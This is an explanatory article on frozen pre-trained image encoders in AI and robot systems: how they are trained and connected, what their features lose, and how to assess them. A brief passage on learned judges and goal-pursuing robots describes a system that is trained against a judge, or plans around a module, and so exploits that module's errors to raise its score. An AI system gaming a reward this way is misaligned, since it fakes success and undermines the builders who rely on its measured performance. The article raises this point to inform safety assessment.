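# Pre-trained image classifiers and other frozen learned modules inside AI systems: how they are used and what safety assurance they need

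## Frozen learned modules and the systems that contain them

A frozen learned module is a trained neural network whose weights stay fixed while the rest of a system learns or operates around it. The usual case is an image encoder that one organisation trained on a very large collection of pictures, and that a robot builder elsewhere downloads and connects to new parts. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into movement commands, reports that their visual encoder is "typically frozen or only lightly fine-tuned". The robot builder may know little about the pictures the encoder was trained on, yet every later part of the system depends on its output.

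### Images, features and heads

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs the calculation on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Once training stops, the network is an ordinary function, so the same input gives the same output.

An image x is stored as a grid of numbers, about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. An encoder f turns that grid into another list of numbers, z = f(x), whose entries are called features. Some encoders give one list for the whole picture, some give one for each small patch, and many current ones give both. A head h is a small trained part that turns z into something usable, such as a label or a distance in metres. The simplest head is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up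 the results. A policy π turns z, often together with readings such as joint angles, into an action.

The complete chain is then h(f(x)) or π(f(x)). If the builder freezes f, training adjusts only h or π. If the builder fine-tunes the chain instead, training also changes the weights of f.

If two images give identical features, f(x₁) = f(x₂), then h(f(x₁)) = h(f(x₂)) for every possible head h, so no further training can enable the head to tell the images apart. Exact matches are rare, and the practical problem is nearly identical features, because the head must then rely on a very small difference.

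### From ImageNet classifiers to general encoders

Researchers began reusing image networks almost as soon as the networks worked well. In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained a close copy of AlexNet, froze all its weights, and used the outputs of its late hidden layers as features for other tasks. On Caltech-101, another set of object photographs, they trained only a linear classifier on these features, with 30 pictures per category. It reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features. The features were useful for this new task even though the network's first guess on ImageNet was wrong 42.9% of the time.

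Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, applied the same method to a different classifier, OverFeat. They took 4,096 numbers per image from it and used a linear classifier on those numbers for scene recognition, fine-grained recognition and attribute detection. For image retrieval, they simply measured the distance between feature lists. They concluded that such features should be the first thing to try in most visual recognition tasks.

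These encoders were still trained on a fixed list of categories. OpenAI's CLIP learned from natural language instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet to predict which text belonged to which picture. A user can type the names of new categories, and the text encoder turns them into a classification head without any training pictures. Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

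Google's SigLIP models continue this approach with a different training objective. The version in use in 2026 is SigLIP 2. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (*SigLIP 2*, 2025) trained it on a dataset of 10 billion images and released it in four sizes, from 86 million to 1 billion weights. In a September 2026 Georgia Tech lecture, *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, Xia and Liu still present it as the frontier successor to CLIP.

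Meta trains its DINO family of encoders without text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, argued that captions only approximate what is in a picture, so an encoder trained on them may lose pixel-level detail. They trained on 142 million selected images without labels. The current version, DINOv3, has 7 billion weights and, according to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, was trained on 1.7 billion images. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3*, also describe smaller versions, starting at 21 million weights, which they made by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce the features of the large one.

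Distillation now also combines encoders from different families. *C-RADIOv4* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes one encoder trained to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3, a network that outlines objects. The robotics team of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng made IronViT from DINOv3 and two other teachers (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *IronViT*). Google DeepMind has released another encoder, *TIPSv2*. A builder who installs C-RADIOv4 and DINOv3 side by side as a safety check on each other could easily overlook that the first was trained partly to imitate the second, so the two may well share some blind spots.

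### Why builders freeze

The oldest reason to freeze a pre-trained network is scarce data. Donahue and colleagues pointed out that a network of AlexNet's size, trained from scratch on a small dataset, will generally overfit, meaning it fits the peculiarities of its few examples and does badly on new ones. A linear head trained on a frozen network's features has far fewer weights to fit, so it is less likely to overfit. The same reasoning applies wherever labels are expensive, and Meta gives the example of mapping forest canopy height from satellite and aerial images.

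Stability matters more in robotics, where demonstrations are few and narrow compared with web-scale image collections, and training the encoder further on them can damage what it already does well. Li and colleagues' reasons for freezing the encoder include preserving its visual representations and having fewer weights to train.

Using the same f for every task also reduces computation when the finished system runs, because the on-board computer evaluates f once per camera frame and can pass z to any number of heads. Siméoni and colleagues stress this saving for devices with little computing power. The encoder can also be the only learned part of a system. In *Back to the Feature* (2026), a method for finding an object's position and orientation in space, DINOv3 supplies the features and nothing else involves training.

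Reports differ on whether freezing an encoder reduces accuracy. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that large pre-trained encoders often do worse at object detection when they stay frozen. Siméoni and colleagues report that a detector built on frozen DINOv3 scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard detection test, ahead of specialised systems with fine-tuned encoders. Both findings can hold because the outcome depends on the encoder and on how much of the system is trained on top of it, so a builder cannot assume either result for a new task.

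### Two meanings of "frozen"

The reasons above mostly concern freezing during training, when f stays fixed while later parts learn. A module is also called frozen if it stays fixed once the system is in service, and it can be frozen in one sense but not the other. When Huang and colleagues tested encoders inside a vision-language model, they froze each encoder while training the connecting part, then unfroze it for the next stage of training. A product built that way could still ship with weights that never change again. A module could also be frozen during training but change in service. Huang and colleagues suggest, as future work, encoders that keep learning from data gathered in deployment.

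A system trained around a frozen module inherits risks from it. Information that f discards stays lost. All heads on one encoder share its weaknesses, so they can fail on the same frame. The parts that learn may come to depend on accidental quirks of z. If the weights are public, an attacker can study the same file that the builder used.

Freezing a module in deployment brings risks that grow with time. If a building gets glass doors or new lighting, for example, the pictures drift away from those in the training and test sets (distribution shift), and the module repeats the same mistake on the same kind of picture until somebody replaces it. But freezing in deployment mostly helps anyone who has to vouch for the system, because test results from March still describe the function running in October. Test results for a module that keeps learning go out of date as the module changes.

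Freezing a module's weights does not fix its function, because its output also depends on how the input is prepared. Donahue and colleagues resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels and kept only the central 224 by 224, which removes about 23% of the area at the edges. A different crop or a new camera changes the features even if the weights stay the same. Upgrading the weights can also cause problems. Tschannen and colleagues gave SigLIP 2 the same architecture as SigLIP so that users could swap the weights. The new weights therefore load into the old system, but the shared architecture does not give the new features the same meaning as the old ones, so any head trained on the old features needs new training and new tests.

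### Goal-pursuing systems

Li and colleagues set out the standard formal description of a robot at work. At each step t, the world is in a state s_t, and the robot receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t. A reward function R(s_t, a_t) scores that action in that state. The policy π(a_t | o_≤t, l) is the probability of each action, given all observations so far and an instruction l. A goal-pursuing system is one that selects or learns actions because they score well on some measure of success. In this notation, it searches, through training or planning, for actions that make the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) large, where γ, a number no greater than 1, controls how much later rewards count.

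Most current vision-language-action models are borderline cases under this definition because they learn by copying human demonstrations. They clearly meet it after further training against a reward, or when they generate several candidate actions and carry out the one with the best score.

The definition matters for a frozen module because some systems influence the inputs their modules receive. A program that sorts a photo archive does not affect which photographs are in it, so an error rate measured on a fair sample will hold for the whole archive. A robot's actions, however, determine which images its module receives next. If the robot also chooses actions by a score that depends on the module, it can favour situations in which the module's errors raise that score.

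### Four roles for one module

A frozen module can supply features, output labels or measurements, evaluate success, or guard against danger. An error rate of, say, 1% means something different in each role.

A module that supplies features has no single error rate, and the figures people use instead can be misleading. Huang and colleagues tested seven encoders on ImageNet labelling, each with a linear head, and six scored between 87.07% and 87.45%. When the same six were frozen and supplied features to an identical small policy, average success rates on seven robot manipulation tasks ranged from 68.8% to 86.1%. SigLIP 2 had the best labelling score of all and the lowest robot score. These results need some caution because Xpeng ran the comparison and its own encoder won, and because results on single tasks varied a good deal between runs.

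A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined 70 frozen encoders with three language models. The encoders' ranking on a linear-head test correlated only moderately with the ranking of the finished systems, at 0.48 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical order. Even results from testing encoders inside a complete system may not hold for a larger one. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) compared four frozen encoders and found that the best choice for a small robot model was not reliably the best for a larger one.

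When the module reports a label or a measurement, the size, direction and timing of errors matter more than their frequency. A robot stops early if a distance reading is half a metre too short, but may collide with something if the reading is half a metre too long. If one percent of the frames in an hour are bad, a controller can smooth over them when they are scattered, but not when they come in one unbroken 36-second stretch. Li and colleagues warn that one perception failure can cascade through a long sequence of actions.

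A learned judge is a trained module whose output is used as the measure of success. Training rewards the judge's mistaken "yes" answers, so it can make them more frequent, and an error rate measured before training may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Distillation is a similar but milder case. The student network is scored on its agreement with frozen teachers, so it is trained to reproduce their mistakes.

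A guard watches for a rare dangerous condition. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tests 24 frozen encoders with linear heads in this role, detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition camera, for instance with a printed photograph. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for evaluating a guard, because if danger is present in one frame out of a thousand, a guard that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Missed dangers and false alarms have very different consequences and need separate figures.

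### The delivery robot

An invented robot will serve as the example from here on. It carries parcels along the corridors of an office building at 2 m/s, a fast walking pace, and it brakes at 1 m/s², losing one metre per second of speed in each second of braking. It has one camera and one frozen encoder, which the builder downloaded and never altered. For each frame the on-board computer calculates z = f(x) once and passes the result to three heads, which the builder trained on pictures from the building:

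| Output | Form | Use in the robot | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features z | list of numbers | input to all three heads | supplies features |
| "Distance to person" | metres | sets the speed | reports a measurement |
| "Parcel delivered" | yes or no | reward while the delivery policy learns | judges success |
| "Person present" | yes or no | triggers the brakes | guards against danger |

The design is a natural choice for a builder with few labelled pictures and a small computer. Its weakness is that the outputs are not independent. Suppose somebody in a dark coat stands in front of a dark door, and z comes out almost the same as for an empty corridor. The guard then reports that nobody is there, and the distance head has no usable trace of a person to measure. Both of the robot's seemingly separate ways of noticing someone in its path therefore fail on the same frame.

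## How a frozen image encoder is trained and connected

What an encoder's features contain depends mainly on how it was trained. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures the error in the output. Details of a picture that help reduce the loss tend to survive in the features, and other details may disappear. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss fastest. The training program computes the gradient backwards, from the output to the input.

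Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and produce one feature list per patch, plus a summary list for the whole picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, has 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Later parts of the system may receive the patch features, the summary, or both.

### What the training objective rewards

In supervised classification, the last layer gives a score s_k for each category k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j). The loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct category. It approaches zero once the network reliably separates chairs from everything else, and no term in it rewards recording where the chair stands or which way it faces. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) argues that such labels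 often reduce an image to one concept from a predefined list. In practice the features keep more information than the category, since AlexNet's features also worked on other tasks, but the objective does not guarantee this.

CLIP's loss compares pictures with whole captions. For a batch of N image–caption pairs, the image encoder produces vectors v₁ … v_N and the text encoder produces t₁ … t_N. The program scales them all to length 1, so the product vᵢ·tⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them and equals 1 when they point the same way. The loss is

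L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·tᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all N captions, and the second contains the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, controls how much differences in cosine affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Encoding a visual detail reduces this loss only if it helps tell the right caption from the others in the batch, so a detail that captions seldom mention, such as whether a door is slightly open, has little effect on training. SigLIP's loss classifies each image–caption combination separately as a match or not, but depends on captions in the same way.

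The same calculation underlies zero-shot classification, CLIP's use of typed category names in place of labelled pictures. The user writes each label as a sentence, for example "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns the K sentences into vectors t₁ … t_K. The probability of label k for a new picture with vector v is then

p(k | x) = exp(v·t_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·t_j/τ)

A zero-shot classifier is a linear head whose weights come from the text encoder. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. Putting the category names in a sentence template added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Changing the wording therefore changes the classifier, even though the image encoder stays frozen.

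Suppose the delivery robot's builder used two labels, "a photo of an empty corridor" and "a photo of a person in a corridor", and one frame had cosines of 0.24 and 0.22 with them. At τ = 0.01, the smallest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, the probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The output looks confident although the cosines differ by only 0.02. The probabilities would still add up to 100% if the frame showed a forklift, because the formula has no option for "neither".

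Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was weak at counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. On most datasets it scored 10% to 25% below a linear head trained on the same features, so some of the weakness comes from the head built from text rather than the encoder.

DINO needs neither labels nor captions. Caron and colleagues cut several crops from each picture, two of them large and the rest small, and altered their colours and sharpness at random. A "student" network processes all the crops and a "teacher" network of the same design processes only the large ones. Each produces a probability distribution over K outputs that have no preset meaning. The loss for a large crop x and a different crop x′ of the same picture is

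−Σ_k P_teacher(x)_k · log P_student(x′)_k

so the student's output for a small piece of the scene must match the teacher's output for most of it. The gradient updates only the student. After each step, the program sets the teacher's weights to a slowly moving average, θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1. Both networks could make the loss tiny by giving the same output for every picture, a failure called collapse. Caron and colleagues prevented it by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores and using a low temperature to sharpen them.

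The resulting features contain the layout of the scene, including the outlines of objects. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) explains that DINOv2 adds a second loss for patches, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student. But training with random colour changes also favours features that stay the same when colours shift. An encoder trained like this could plausibly keep little information about whether an indicator lamp is red or green, and a builder who needs that difference should test whether the features capture it.

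### A linear head

A linear head computes Wz + b from the encoder's features z, and training changes only W and b. The gradient stops at z, so the builder can run the encoder once over all the training pictures, store the features, and train the head on them. Caron and colleagues also tested a method with no trained head. They stored the features of labelled pictures and chose each new picture's label by a vote among the 20 nearest stored features. With a small DINO encoder, this method reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

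A linear head has no access to pixels and can use only information that a weighted sum of the encoder's features can extract. A poor result therefore does not prove that the encoder discarded the information, because a head with more layers might recover it. What a head can detect also depends on which features it receives. A head on the summary list can indicate that a person is in the picture, and a head applied to each patch can also indicate where.

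### A projection into a language model

A language model first turns each piece of text into a vector. A projection converts image features into vectors of the same length, so the builder can place them in the model's input next to the text. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) calls projectors the defining connector of the systems it groups as "Era 2", which include LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral.

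LLaVA is a simple case. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) computed the language model's input as H = W·Z, where Z holds features from a frozen CLIP encoder and W is a trained matrix. They first trained W alone on 595,000 image–caption pairs, measuring the loss on the words the language model produced. The gradient passed back through the frozen language model to update W and went no further. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout.

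Accounts differ on which parts of LLaVA are frozen. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes most of the language model as frozen too, so describing a system as "built like LLaVA" is not enough to show which weights its developers changed.

The training text limits the system as much as the features do. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 158,000 examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. Even if Z represented a trailing cable on the floor, the language model could learn to mention the cable from an example only if the caption or list included it, or if GPT-4 added it by chance.

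*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a much narrower connection. It freezes both the image encoder and the language model and trains a network of 188 million weights, called the Q-Former, between them. The Q-Former has 32 trained query vectors that collect information from the image features, and it outputs 32 lists of 768 numbers. One of the paper's encoders produces 257 lists of 1,024 numbers, so the Q-Former cuts the total from 263,168 numbers to 24,576. The Q-Former first learned from images and captions without the language model. In a second stage, the gradient passed back through the frozen language model into the Q-Former and stopped before the image encoder.

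This bottleneck is meant to pass on the visual information most relevant to text and drop the rest. In the zero-shot tests, the question came after the 32 image vectors in the language model's input, so the selection reflected the training captions, not the question. If the Q-Former drops the direction of an arrow on an exit sign, the language model can't recover it when a question asks for it.

The Q-Former takes its input from the encoder's second-to-last layer, because that gave slightly better results than the last layer. Two systems can therefore use the same frozen encoder but take different features from it.

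### Measuring what the encoder contributes

When the language model also learns, a good final score is weak evidence that the encoder is good, because the language model may have adapted to poor features or learned which answers are common. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) used a stricter protocol in which they froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a small multi-layer network between them, the bridge. They repeated the test with different encoders and with two language models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. They also tested an encoder with random weights, as a baseline for what the bridge and the language model can achieve without learned visual features.

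The three trained encoders had the same design and were trained on the same pool of about 92 million image–text pairs, but with different training objectives. One used CLIP's loss and another used SigLIP's. The third, LeVLJEPA, was trained to predict the caption's vector from the image's vector and the image's from the caption's, without comparing against wrong captions. VQAv2 is a set of open-ended questions about pictures.

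| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear head | VQAv2 with Llama | VQAv2 with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | not reported | not reported | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| CLIP loss | 47.3% | 65.8% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| SigLIP loss | 50.8% | 66.3% | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| LeVLJEPA | 42.5% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 54.1% |

The random encoder already reaches 43.2% with Llama, so CLIP-style training accounts for only 8.4 points of the 51.6%. The zero-shot ranking is the exact reverse of the VQAv2 ranking. Kuhn and colleagues' explanation is that CLIP's and SigLIP's losses apply only to one vector for the whole image, while the bridge reads the patches, which those losses shape only indirectly.

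On POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is present, half the correct answers are "yes". With Llama, the share of "yes" answers differed from half by 19.7 points for the SigLIP-trained encoder and 1.2 points for LeVLJEPA. A lean towards "yes" would cause false alarms in the delivery robot's "person present" guard and make its "parcel delivered" judge reward deliveries that never happened.

A score under this protocol is best read as a lower limit on what the features contain, because the bridge may fail to extract some of the information in them. The evidence is also narrow, because Kuhn and colleagues were testing their own method, with one small encoder design and two small language models. Their error margins cover repeated training of the bridge but not of the encoders. The protocol is still useful to builders, who can apply it to any encoder that exposes its patch features.

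### A vision-language-action model

In their survey of robot safety, Li and colleagues describe three parts that modern vision-language-action models share: a visual encoder, a language backbone that combines image features with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the robot command. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released example. Its two visual encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each turn the camera picture into 256 patch vectors, and the system joins the two vectors for each patch into one longer vector. A projector passes the result to Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, which outputs seven numbers that specify how the robot's arm and gripper move.

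Llama 2 can output only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the developers divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins and overwrote the 256 least-used tokens with them. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, which keeps rare outliers from widening the bins but also prevents the model from outputting anything more extreme. If the delivery robot's builder copied this scheme, and hard braking made up less than 1% of the demonstrations, the hardest braking could fall outside the range of possible commands.

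Other decoders output continuous numbers. Some produce them in a single pass, and others use flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a suitable action. Many models output a chunk of several future actions from one observation. If a robot travelling at 2 m/s carries out half a second of actions before it processes a new picture, it covers a metre in that time, and the model's commands do not change if a person steps out.

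OpenVLA's encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, are frozen in service but were fine-tuned during training. OpenVLA's developers found this fine-tuning crucial and suspected that the original features lacked fine spatial detail, although *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the encoders generally helped. During training, the gradient from the action tokens updates both encoders, so published test results for the originals no longer describe the versions in the robot. A builder also cannot check what the encoders originally learned from, because the developers of SigLIP and DINOv2 released the weights but not the training data.

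*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* uses a protocol much like Kuhn and colleagues' to isolate the encoder's effect in a system like this. The protocol freezes the language model and action decoder, replaces the encoder, and trains only a small projector.

### Planning in feature space

An encoder can also supply the space in which a system plans. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, kept DINOv2 frozen and trained a second network p to predict how its patch features change when the robot acts. The training data were recordings of actions and pictures, without rewards. The loss was

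L = ‖ p(z_{t−k} … z_t, a_{t−k} … a_t) − f(o_{t+1}) ‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted features and those of the next picture. The gradient updates p, along with a small network that encodes the actions, and stops at the features. Freezing f has an extra benefit here. If this loss could also change f, the two networks could reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same features.

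The user sets a goal by supplying a picture o_g of the desired result. The planner gives each sequence of actions a score, C = ‖ẑ_T − f(o_g)‖², where ẑ_T is the prediction for the final step. To find a sequence with a low score, the planner draws many at random, predicts the result of each, keeps the best, draws new ones close to those, and repeats. The robot carries out the start of the best plan and then plans again from a new picture. Planning changes no weights. The planner could also use the gradient of C with respect to the actions, but Zhou and colleagues got better results from the random search.

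The main maze and pushing tasks used 50 pairs of start and goal in simulation. The system pushed a T-shaped block into position in 90% of trials with patch features, 44% with only DINO's summary list, and 20% with a standard ImageNet classifier. In a simple maze, every encoder reached at least 94%. The summary list held enough information to move a point through a maze, but it had lost spatial detail that the pushing task needed. On a pushing task with object shapes that were absent from training, the system succeeded in only 34% of trials.

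The planner measures success only by the distance between features, so it scores two outcomes with the same features equally. All patches count equally in that distance. Suppose the delivery robot's goal picture shows a parcel at an office door, and the parcel covers 2 of 196 patches. A plan that reaches the door without the parcel could score almost as well as a delivery, while a real delivery with a bystander in view could score worse. The planner also computes this distance only for the last step, so the builder would have to account separately for collisions on the way.

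### Designs without a clear boundary

Some designs freeze only part of the encoder. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, gave a robot model one frozen encoder and one trained encoder and joined their outputs, z = [f_frozen(o), f_trained(o)]. The frozen encoder is meant to keep the general features while the system adapts to the robot. If the original model has only one encoder, they copy it and freeze one copy. A builder can test the frozen encoder separately, but the result doesn't limit how the whole system behaves, because the later parts don't have to rely on that encoder.

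*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA in which the wording of the task instruction adjusts the features inside both image encoders. Each encoder is then a function f(x, l) of the picture x and the instruction l, so a test set of pictures alone no longer covers its inputs.

Encoder-free models cut the picture into patches and pass these to the language model through little more than a linear projection. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) list Fuyu, Gemma 4, EVE, BREEN and Tuna-2 as examples. They tried to reconstruct pictures from the vectors that enter the language model. With Fuyu and Gemma 4, they could usually read short codes printed in the picture from the reconstructions. With three models that have a separate encoder, they could locate the code but never read it in full. A separate encoder removes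 fine detail that an encoder-free model passes on. A robot might need that detail to read a door number, but anyone with access to the stored vectors can recover it too.

An encoder-free model's perception is much harder to check separately. With a frozen encoder, an assessor can run f on test pictures without the robot, record z, and later confirm that the installed file is the one that passed. An encoder-free model has no such file, and its remaining projection does too little processing for a test of it to show whether the system can detect a person. The assessor can still attach a test head to an inner layer of the language model, but further training can change what that layer represents, and its values may depend on the instruction as well as the picture. The alternative is to test the complete model on combinations of pictures and instructions. Testing every combination of 1,000 pictures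 and 50 instructions takes 50,000 runs, whereas a frozen encoder that takes only pictures needs 1,000.

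## What frozen features preserve and what they lose

A head cannot separate two pictures that have identical features. Information theory turns this limit into a minimum error rate for everything that receives the picture only through a frozen encoder.

### The limit on every head

Let Y be the correct action for a scene, X the camera picture, Z = f(X) its features, and A the action that the system takes. If the picture reaches the later parts only through f, these four form a chain, Y → X → Z → A, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information I(Y; X), measured in bits, is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality is

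I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

so each step can keep information about the correct action or lose it, but cannot add any. The proof of the left-hand part is short. There are two ways to split the information that Z and A together give about Y:

I(Y; Z) + I(Y; A | Z) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; Z | A)

The term I(Y; A | Z) is zero because A adds no information about Y once Z is known. The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y; Z) is at least as large as I(Y; A).

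An error rate is easier to use than a number of bits. For any features z, the best possible head picks the action most often correct for scenes with those features. It still errs with probability 1 − max_y P(y | z), and the average of this probability over all frames is the lowest error rate any head can reach.

Suppose the delivery robot has only two actions, braking and driving on. In 99% of frames, the features determine which one is right. In the remaining 1%, the features are identical, but half of the scenes contain a person and half are empty. The lowest possible error rate is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% of all frames. At ten frames per second, that is 180 wrong decisions an hour. A larger head, more training pictures or a random choice would not lower this error rate.

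If the ambiguous frames were 90% empty and 10% occupied, the minimum error rate would fall to 0.1%, but the head that achieved it would be more dangerous because the robot would drive on every time and miss every person in those frames. The builder could make the robot brake on all of them instead, which would raise the error rate to 0.9% but make every error a needless stop. This works only if the head has learned that such features sometimes mean a person. If all the training pictures with those features showed empty corridors, training would not have taught the head to brake for them.

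The limit also applies to a frozen encoder inside a safety filter, which overrides dangerous commands. It does not apply to information that bypasses the current frame's features. A laser scanner could detect the person in the dark coat, and so could a head that also receives features from earlier frames, if the person had just walked past a white wall. Fine-tuning changes f and can therefore raise I(Y; Z), but never above I(Y; X), so no encoder can detect the person from a picture of a completely dark corridor.

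### Nearly identical features

Exact matches are rare, so strictly speaking Z may contain nearly all the information in X, in which case the inequality rules out very little. The practical limit depends on how far apart the features of two kinds of scene are, relative to the variation within each kind.

Suppose a linear head combines the features into a single score to distinguish occupied corridors from empty ones. Suppose also that the two are equally common, that their average scores differ by d, and that the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, and its error rate is Φ(−d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is 16% if d = 2σ, 2.3% if d = 4σ and 0.13% if d = 6σ. Training the head selects a weighted sum of the features, but the frozen encoder determines d/σ for every possible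 sum.

The head's capacity also matters, and a representation with less information can work better. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a small robot policy whose encoder produces 256 patch vectors for each camera view. One version passed all 256 to the part that generates actions. In another, a small trained network condensed them into 48 vectors, and the robot's instruction influenced what it selected. The 48 vectors are computed only from the patch vectors and the instruction, so they cannot contain information that those inputs lack. Yet the robot completed 97.0% of its simulated tasks with 48 vectors and 83.2% with all 256.

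Most of that difference came from ten tasks in which the scene looks the same whatever the goal, so only the instruction identifies the goal. Success on these tasks was 95.8% with the condensed vectors and 55.8% without them. The action generator was very small and apparently could not extract the relevant details from so many vectors. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder along with the rest of the system in both versions, so the patch vectors also differed, and the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the condensed vectors.

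### Blind spots in current encoders

CLIP is well known for producing very similar features for some pairs of pictures that look clearly different to a person. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) studied these "CLIP-blind pairs". The researchers collected 150 pairs, identified by hand the details that the encoder had missed, and wrote 300 simple questions about them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. They put these questions, known as the MMVP benchmark, to LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4V, Gemini and three other vision-language models, and counted a pair as correct only if the model correctly answered both questions about that pair.

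Scoring by pairs is a good way to expose lost information. Suppose a model receives the same features for two pictures, and the same question has opposite answers for them. The model will give the same answer both times and be right once. It would score 50% if the benchmark counted single questions, which looks like partial understanding, but 0% if the benchmark counted only pairs with both answers correct.

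The models from 2024 are now out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. Huang and colleagues connected newer encoders to the same 7-billion-weight language model and reported MMVP scores of 46.7% for DINOv3, 54.0% for SigLIP 2, 54.7% for C-RADIOv4 and 52.7% for PE-Core, another encoder trained with text. All the scores they list are multiples of 1/150, which suggests that they counted pairs. If so, systems with current encoders still fail on about half the pairs.

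This does not prove that the encoders lose the details. Huang and colleagues did not keep the encoders frozen throughout, so training may have corrected their features, and the remaining fault could lie in the connecting part or the language model. The benchmark may also miss some weaknesses, because its pairs are ones that CLIP confuses and a newer encoder may confuse others.

An encoder can preserve one kind of detail well and another poorly. On CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects, Huang and colleagues' system scored 90.6% with SigLIP 2 and 50.3% with DINOv3. DINOv3 did better than SigLIP 2 when they froze the encoders and trained heads to estimate depth in indoor scenes. The typical error was 0.320 with DINOv3, 0.459 with SigLIP 2, 0.611 with PE-Core and 0.295 with C-RADIOv4. The four encoders with the smallest depth errors also had the four highest success rates in Huang and colleagues'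 robot manipulation tests.

Depth error may be a poor guide to choosing an encoder for a robot. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between depth error and policy success. The study tested nine encoders in four simulated settings, training policies on the frozen features with 50 demonstrations per task. Policy success had an average correlation of −0.07 with depth estimation and −0.02 with ImageNet accuracy, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

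A broader measure predicted policy success much better. Dong and colleagues trained linear layers to recover the simulator's full description of the scene from the features, including each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the position of the robot's arm. The accuracy of this recovery correlated with policy success at 0.75 on average. But different settings favoured different encoders. ImageNet-trained ones did well in a setting with simple, cartoon-like graphics, and the DINO family did well in detailed kitchens, where locating objects mattered more.

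Nine encoders is a small sample for estimating a correlation, but the bigger problem for safety is that the measure is relative. For each property of the scene, Dong and colleagues rescaled the results so that the worst encoder scored 0 and the best scored 1. An encoder can therefore score high by outperforming the others in the comparison, even if the delivery robot could not use it to locate a person accurately enough to stop in time.

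### Shortcuts and inherited bias

Even if the features contain the right information, a head may learn a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training pictures for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. For example, if the delivery robot's builder photographed people mostly at midday and empty corridors mostly at night, a head could do well in training by detecting bright light instead of people.

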